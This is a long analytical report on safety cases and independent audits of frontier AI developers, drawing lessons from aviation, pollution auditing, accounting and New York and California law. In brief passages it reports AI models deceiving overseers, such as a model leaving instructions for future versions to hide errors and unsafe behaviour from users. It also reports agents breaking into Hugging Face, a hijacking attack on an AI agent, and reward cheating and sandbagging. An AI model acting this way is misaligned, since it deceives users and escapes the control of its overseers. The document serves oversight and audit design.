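On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning runs, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI thinks the new complexity that emerges at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

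Much of the published guidance lists practices that the safety case should document. Staff and AI agents should check the training environments for flaws that reward cheating. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set levels at which they would halt further progress. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, which might otherwise learn to make its reasoning look good. The guidelines also include containment, monitoring and tamper-proof records.

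IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the guidelines also call for each safety case to be reviewed by several senior managers, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a personal reason to take it seriously, although they presumably also gain if the training succeeds. Another guideline calls for written dissents, in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why.

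thezvi considers the proposals far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about the reliance on listing the remaining risks. This is the weakness of the first premise in the cyber example, since a list covers only what its authors thought of. A collection of good practices lacks something else as well. To become a safety case, it needs a claim about how much risk remains and an argument that the practices together keep the risk that low.

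OpenAI put some of this into effect within weeks. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a system announced on 9 November that can halt research jobs. OpenAI says every research job that runs an AI agent must be linked to an approved safety case. This requirement makes it harder for researchers to skip the paperwork, but it can't show whether the approved case is any good.

On 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes and said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The word "may" leaves unclear which decisions the group reviews.

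The guidelines and this general description are public, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a safety case for any particular training run or said how often a manager has used the veto. Outsiders know roughly what a case should contain, but can't see the top claim in an actual case, the risk the company accepted or any dissents it overruled.

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a public safety case, though the company doesn't call them that. Each is meant to explain how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and to judge the overall risk. Anthropic tried the approach in October 2025 with a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work or their control over AI. The report concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe in this way was very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed the reasoning. Readers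 can follow such an argument and disagree with a step, which they can't do with OpenAI's training cases. They still have to trust the redacted evidence unless an outside reviewer has seen it, and Anthropic chooses the level of risk it argues for.

### The Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The year before, the Ministry of Defence had accepted a safety case that BAE Systems had prepared for the aircraft. In the Nimrod Review (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and BAE finished its part with about 40% of the hazards still open. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire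 risk and prevented the accident.

Feakins and colleagues call this kind of failure "paper safety". An AI developer could easily repeat it when its staff have used the previous model for months without a disaster, the release date is near, and everyone expects the new safety case to reach the same conclusion as the last one.

The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages the problem. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias affects honest people too. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be dangerous. She also found little evidence on whether safety cases make industries safer, which is a serious gap because their record in other industries is the main reason for bringing them to AI.

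Defeaters partly answer Leveson's criticism, because authors who must record the strongest objections to their case have to look for them. But they can still fill the record with objections they know how to answer, so it helps to give someone else the job of finding them. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers originally proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence rejected them. That history is a reason to be careful with the term, but it doesn't show that a rival argument would be useless. A separate team that had its own testing budget and got credit for every flaw it found would be biased in the opposite direction from the developer.

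Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. They say that most AI work leaves this out and treats the safety case as something to write once the model exists, to justify a release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

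The comparison has limits because AI developers, unlike aircraft engineers, often don't know which design decisions prevent which failures. But they do make early decisions that affect the danger. For instance, they can keep information about weapons out of the training data or reject a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Developers who start their safety case from the finished model never have to explain those choices. OpenAI's guidelines move the argument earlier, into training, and its reviews at each stage come closer to what Feakins and colleagues want. But reinforcement learning still begins after the company has settled the model's basic design and most of its data.

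The Ministry of Defence expects its contractors to keep a safety case up to date until the equipment goes out of service. A safety case for an AI model could list in advance the events that would make it lapse. In the cyber example, these might be a success on the practice network, the theft of the model or the end of the six months. Someone would have to watch for these events after release and have the authority to withdraw the model, because a lapsed case is no better than the Nimrod's if nobody acts on it.

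The remaining safeguard is independent challenge, which the Nimrod safety case also had, at least formally. The ministry had hired the defence research company QinetiQ as an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without checking it properly.

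## Independent assessment: access, depth and levels of assurance

QinetiQ's independence added little assurance, because an outsider's opinion is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. How much evidence an outside assessor of AI can gather depends mostly on what the developer lets them see and for how long.

There are reasons to involve outsiders besides a developer's conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer's staff can't anticipate every way a system might cause harm, and that people in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves. Outsiders who work with several developers can also notice when one has missed a problem that another has already solved.

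### What each kind of access can show

An assessor with an ordinary public account can check a claim that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks by trying to get it to write attack code, but a refusal could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that a filter blocked the answer. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had no more access than this at the end of 2025.

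If the developer switches off the safeguards, the assessor can measure what the model is able to do without them, which shows what could happen if someone got past the filters or stole the model. The assessor may also get to read the model's written reasoning, which sometimes reveals that the model has recognised the test. The score still depends on how hard the testers tried and, as OpenAI points out, on the software around the model.

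An assessor with access to a model's internals can examine the numbers that make up the network and the signals that pass through it as it works. The assessor can also train a copy of the model further on hacking tasks. If the copy's score jumps after very little training, the original may have been underperforming. Researchers look for signs of deception in the signals too, but they can't yet reliably read a model's intentions from them.

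Training records can reveal problems that tests of the finished model miss. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider who tested only the released model might never have learned of this.

Staff interviews help an assessor find out whether people follow the written policy and what they worry about, but they are less reliable for measurement. In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but benchmark scores suggested that Anthropic's models were improving only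 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things and may both be right, but an assessor who relied only on interviews could have badly overestimated how much progress had sped up.

Decision records, such as release checklists and meeting minutes, show what a company did when a test result was inconvenient. Staff may write them with a future auditor in mind, so it helps to compare them with what people say in interviews.

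### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of frontier developers on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust. The costs and dates below are rough estimates from January 2026. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Can't detect | Estimated cost | Readiness |
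|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal information about that system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
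| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals; samples of training records; full safety cases; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
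| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The assurance levels indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the company is. For example, an AAL-3 audit could leave little doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor.

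The most important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors look for mistakes and carelessness, assuming that the company isn't deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical. Suppose staff ignored an alarm in 5% of a company's incident records. An auditor who draws 60 records at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.95^60). But if the company chooses the 60 records, or removes the worst ones first, a clean sample gives very little assurance that staff responded to alarms.

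To rule out deception, the auditor must also check that the records are complete, using evidence the company can't easily alter. For example, a large training run needs many chips, so an auditor who could account for all of a company's chips would notice a secret run. AAL-3 includes this kind of accounting for major training runs, and AAL-4 adds checks on the hardware itself.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at either level would probably catch a careless developer but miss a dishonest one. That may be acceptable for many claims, but least so when an honest answer would stop a valuable release, because the company then has the strongest reason to hide something.

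### How a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of abstraction error, the mistake of judging the whole from one part.

Portfolio blindness is judging a company by its most visible model. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it kept for internal use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from a single jump. That argument fails once the internal models are included, so even an accurate audit of Anthropic's public products would have given the wrong impression of its pace.

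Configuration drift occurs when a system changes after an audit, or when the audited version already differed slightly from the one in use. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, but that OpenAI was already expanding it. Some of their findings could therefore have been out of date before the review ended.

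Parts of a system that seem safe separately can also be unsafe together. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

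In the last form, the auditor examines the product's security but not the security of the company's secrets. A chatbot might have strict logins, usage limits and good monitoring for abuse, while the servers that store the model are poorly protected. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

They conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis, though few auditors can examine all of one.

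### Assessments before 2026's embedded programmes

Governments were among the first outsiders to get early access to AI models. Digital Watch's *OpenAI and Anthropic sign AI safety deals with US government* reports that in 2024 the two companies agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test important new models before release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release, and in its work with OpenAI it has tried to break the safeguards against biological misuse. Brundage and colleagues write that the two institutes have found problems that developers fixed before release. Some of these arrangements let government testers see a model's reasoning and the developer's internal documents.

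The ChatGPT Agent case also shows a limit of testing before release. Early access helped CAISI understand the system, but it found the two flaws only after people had started using the product. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the results could decline to take part next time.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's written risk assessments as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of the October 2025 sabotage report one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR's *Featured Research* lists two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in March and May 2026. Reviewing a developer's argument is a good way to find a weak step in it, but the reviewer starts with the risks the developer chose to write about. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although developers give it access and free use of their models.

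METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) compared four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. In the summary, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. Without that statement, readers couldn't tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or the main reason for a conclusion.

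For its investigation of Anthropic's research pace, published on 5 November 2026, METR worked for about 11 weeks with internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. It estimated that progress had sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Because the interval includes two, the estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold of a doubled pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report as suggesting that it had.

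However, readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. That is a reasonable argument in this case, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, without seeing all the evidence.

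Assessments of ordinary AI products are at an earlier stage. The method from Kim and colleagues includes a chart of responsibilities, interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template. The researchers applied it themselves to the document-tagging and housing tools, then interviewed six experts about it. They concluded that assessors could use it to find problems specific to each system, but would need to adapt it to each organisation. The trial is encouraging but small, and it doesn't show that other assessors would find the same problems or that the method would work on a frontier model.

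### Embedded assessors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains what assessors should gain from the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised them in September 2026. Embedded assessors can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and speak to staff. This lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which outsiders can hardly do by testing a finished model. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for embedded assessors' access or settled how to fund them.

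In October, Anthropic began giving employee-level access to six people from METR. They have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture (its basic design), according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

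Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly challenge these without revealing the redacted material. These terms followed a dispute over what assessors could publish. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible.

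METR is the only assessor in the highest of three planned tiers. Assessors in the middle tier get less information but may publish without approval, subject to similar redactions. Assessors in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will test models and safeguards.

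This is close to what Anthropic promised, but six people can't examine everything a frontier developer does. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of inspectors, backed by decades of established practice. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

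The investigation of the summer incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face supports his concern. Three outside researchers had six days on site, over three visits, and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had considerably worse judgement than human researchers, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

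The limit on METR's access to architecture could also matter. A new design that made a model's reasoning harder to read would weaken several safeguards at once, and METR might not be able to examine the design.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's earlier pilot with METR and Redwood was restrictive. Each of the two sent one researcher, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the laptops never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the assessors could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

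The agreements of 16 November 2026 allow more, though the terms differ for each assessor.

| Assessor | Scope and duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions; six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data and results; monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
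| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader review of monitoring is under discussion | Samples of model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, tests and results; safety case documents; researchers who can explain them | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
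| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals, to monitor and correct training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The tasks are useful. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and Transluce is checking the tests that OpenAI's other safety claims depend on. Goodfire's role looks less like an independent assessment because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work.

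Critics mainly object that the assessors have less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read Slack, the chat system where staff discuss their work. Only two of the four seem able to interview employees. OpenAI also approves in advance whom Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee can't easily report a problem in confidence.

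Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, but much less than the approach Brundage and colleagues recommend, in which auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion whenever a company refuses access without a good reason.

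The narrow scope is a more serious problem than the lack of access to Slack. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, with employee-like access to code and infrastructure, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller. Even a flawless study of one training run can't rule out problems in another. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is a central purpose of embedding assessors.

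Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from the September pledge. They had worked closely with the outside team on the Hugging Face investigation. thezvi reports that OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw assessors negotiating for small improvements in access after the company's chief executive had promised far more. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, so their view isn't neutral, but they know first-hand how it treats outside assessors. Their dismissal could also make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors, even if it was justified.

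OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argues that the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its key safety claims. That may well be true for Apollo's questions about training, because an assessor can study whether training rewarded deception without reading anyone's messages. But an assessor would need those messages, or at least free access to staff, to find out whether managers ignored a warning.

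### The readiness dates against events

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026. METR's comparison of four companies partly met that standard. It used internal models and non-public information, but its assessment window was only a month. The autumn investigation of Anthropic lasted months and combined internal data with interviews, but it covered one main question at one company. An AAL-2 audit would also check whether the company followed its own release rules and verify most of its safety case. METR's team at Anthropic now has the access to attempt this, while OpenAI's assessors would need much more information about how the company makes decisions. AAL-2 therefore seems at least several months late.

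The early 2027 estimate for AAL-3 depended on large investments starting soon. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for independent evaluation, together about $400 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-3 audit would cost several million dollars a year, so a lack of money need not prevent one. But AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, funding from someone other than the developer, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. The auditors would also need authority to examine any system or decision, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has granted.

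## Who checks the auditors

Even an auditor with full access may have a reason to overlook problems. In most kinds of auditing, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose that client and put off others, while one known to be lenient gets more work.

Rechecking some of the auditors' work makes them less tempted to file false reports. Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor $1 million in future profit. If a regulator rechecks one report in 100 and always recognises a false one, the penalty must exceed $100 million to make lying unprofitable, and few audit firms could pay that much. If the regulator rechecks one in five, anything over $5 million is enough. Many auditors would be honest without these checks, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

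An assessor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR, for example, reviews developers' risk reports without pay, but a company embarrassed by its findings might give it less access next time.

AI auditing is also so new that customers can hardly tell good auditors from bad ones. In 2025 the UK government counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market but found the quality of their services unclear. Some certificates in AI assurance exist, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks whether certifiers and testers are competent. Assurance firms struggle to find people with all the technical and legal skills they need, and mostly train their own auditors.

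### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have had to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors measure each factory's pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to make those reports more honest.

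Many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements, even though the existing rules looked strict. Factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

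The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. The rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, so they no longer depended on the factory for money.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
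- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some factories audited under the old rules, and found widespread false reporting. For airborne particles, the auditors' readings put 7% of factories over the legal limit, while the repeat readings put 59% over it. The auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found 19% in that range. Auditors probably chose such figures because narrow compliance looks less suspicious than very low readings.

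Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced false reports by about 80%. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between readings, and the dirtiest factories reduced it the most.

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the main problem was the incentives, not a shortage of honest or competent auditors.

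The researchers tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. For example, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings. The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished violations. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty.

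### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who depends on a developer for future work has the same reason to be lenient as a pollution auditor, so changing who chooses and pays the auditor should help in AI too. Rechecking the auditor's work is harder to apply to AI, because a pollution reading has a right answer that a second team can get close to by measuring the same chimney soon afterwards.

A second team of AI auditors could rerun a test on an exact copy of the model. This would expose an auditor who had invented the results, but not one who had honestly run a test that was too easy. If neither team finds a dangerous ability, both may have stopped looking too early. Paying auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat, could make this worse, because the surest way to match the second team's result is to run only the standard tests.

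One way to check auditors is to test them on a problem whose answer is already known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could have someone train a hidden dangerous behaviour into a copy of a model, then give that copy to the auditors without telling them it has been altered. Auditors who missed the behaviour would deserve less trust when they assessed the real model, though even those who found it might miss a behaviour that arose by accident in training.

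Random assignment would also be difficult, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer and they specialise in different dangers. A lottery might assign biosecurity experts to investigate deception. A central pool of money, raised for example through a levy on developers, would be easier to set up.

### Enron and the PIP implants

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron and approved accounts that hid much of its debt. Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, it had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a partner who refused to approve the accounts would have risked losing both. When one of Andersen's own accounting experts objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron work. Andersen also had staff based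 in Enron's offices, but this close access didn't make the auditors willing to challenge their client. Assessors embedded in AI developers could fail in the same way.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This private nonprofit decides who may audit public companies, inspects samples of their work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. The Act also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and had a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, hire the auditor. But the company still pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally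 changed outside auditors' incentives.

The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system, as EU law required before PIP could sell the implants. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but announced every visit, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. It neither examined PIP's business records nor ordered tests of the implants. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

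Even an honest certifier could have missed the fraud, because PIP controlled what the inspectors saw. EU rules for medical devices adopted in 2017 require certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test product samples. The rules also tightened government supervision of the certifiers, which the EU calls notified bodies.

### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must hire an independent auditor every year to check them for bias by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

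The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the audit reports and applicant notices of 391 employers. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its hiring tool. The law applies only if the tool's score is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. Two companies could therefore use identical software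 and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. The researchers estimate that breaking the law costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. That may help explain why 96% of the impact ratios in the audits they found were above 0.8.

The published audits have weaknesses of their own. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 that could be found by early November 2024, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The audits were often missing data on applicants' sex and race. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84, but rejects another 40 people who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the tool selected only 30% of women and the true ratio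 is 0.6. The paper concluded that many of the tools could fall below 0.8 once missing data is accounted for.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, reported on how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. According to DLA Piper, the department had agreed to most of the recommended changes.

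The second review worked much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. It showed that the department's own reviews were unreliable, but only after the law had been in force for more than two years. It also couldn't show how many employers had failed to commission a required audit.

### California's two laws

In September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors. Unlike Illinois, California doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. From January 2029, the first law, AB 1405, will require anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit to be registered with the state. Covered audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

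To register, auditors give the state information about their services, qualifications and procedures. Registration should help customers compare auditors, but it doesn't test their competence. According to Mondaq, auditors can't review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says that people will be able to report misconduct by auditors, and that the state can remove offenders from the register. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements because their own board already regulates them.

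An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company a month later therefore still has a reason to please it, although a separate rule bars auditors with an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

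The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and a state agency decides whether they qualify. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a company can still reward leniency by hiring the same verifier again. Choosing auditors this way helped corrupt the audits in Gujarat.

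The benefit to developers shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed a version in which certification by a private body would have protected a developer from civil lawsuits over harm its AI caused. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a lawsuit. Immunity would have persuaded more developers to seek an audit, but it would also have made a lenient verifier very valuable to them and left victims of a bad audit without compensation. The weaker rule avoids these problems, though developers may decide an audit isn't worth the cost if they can't predict how much weight a court will give it.

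On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to move faster. The rules for becoming a verifier are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months sooner than before. The auditor register must open in 2027 instead of by January 2029, though Mondaq gives the new deadline as both 1 May and 1 December. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier developers, having them check safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

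SB 813 doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests. Verifiers must report to the state every year on their methods and any changes in their funding or governance, but they don't have to submit the audits themselves. The state must have a procedure for considering whether to suspend a verifier that makes false statements in its audit reports, but it could easily never find out about the false statements.

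The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose would fill this gap by reading unredacted audit reports. This "auditor of auditors" could notice that one firm never finds serious problems, or that one auditor omits a test another considers essential. But it would need to hire from the same small pool of experts as the auditors. It would also need the power to examine the underlying evidence, because an auditor can write a convincing report about tests that nobody ran.

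### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK is starting with individual auditors instead of firms. In September 2025 the government announced a consortium to prepare for an AI assurance profession. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and work out what information they should get from the companies they assess. Professional certification or registration could follow, probably beginning with AI auditors. A separate £11 million fund will support new assurance methods.

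The government also considered certifying particular methods, such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It judged the market too immature for either, partly because certifying a method now could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. That caution seems right. New York prescribed one narrow measure of bias, and an auditor could calculate it correctly without learning much about whether the tool was fair.

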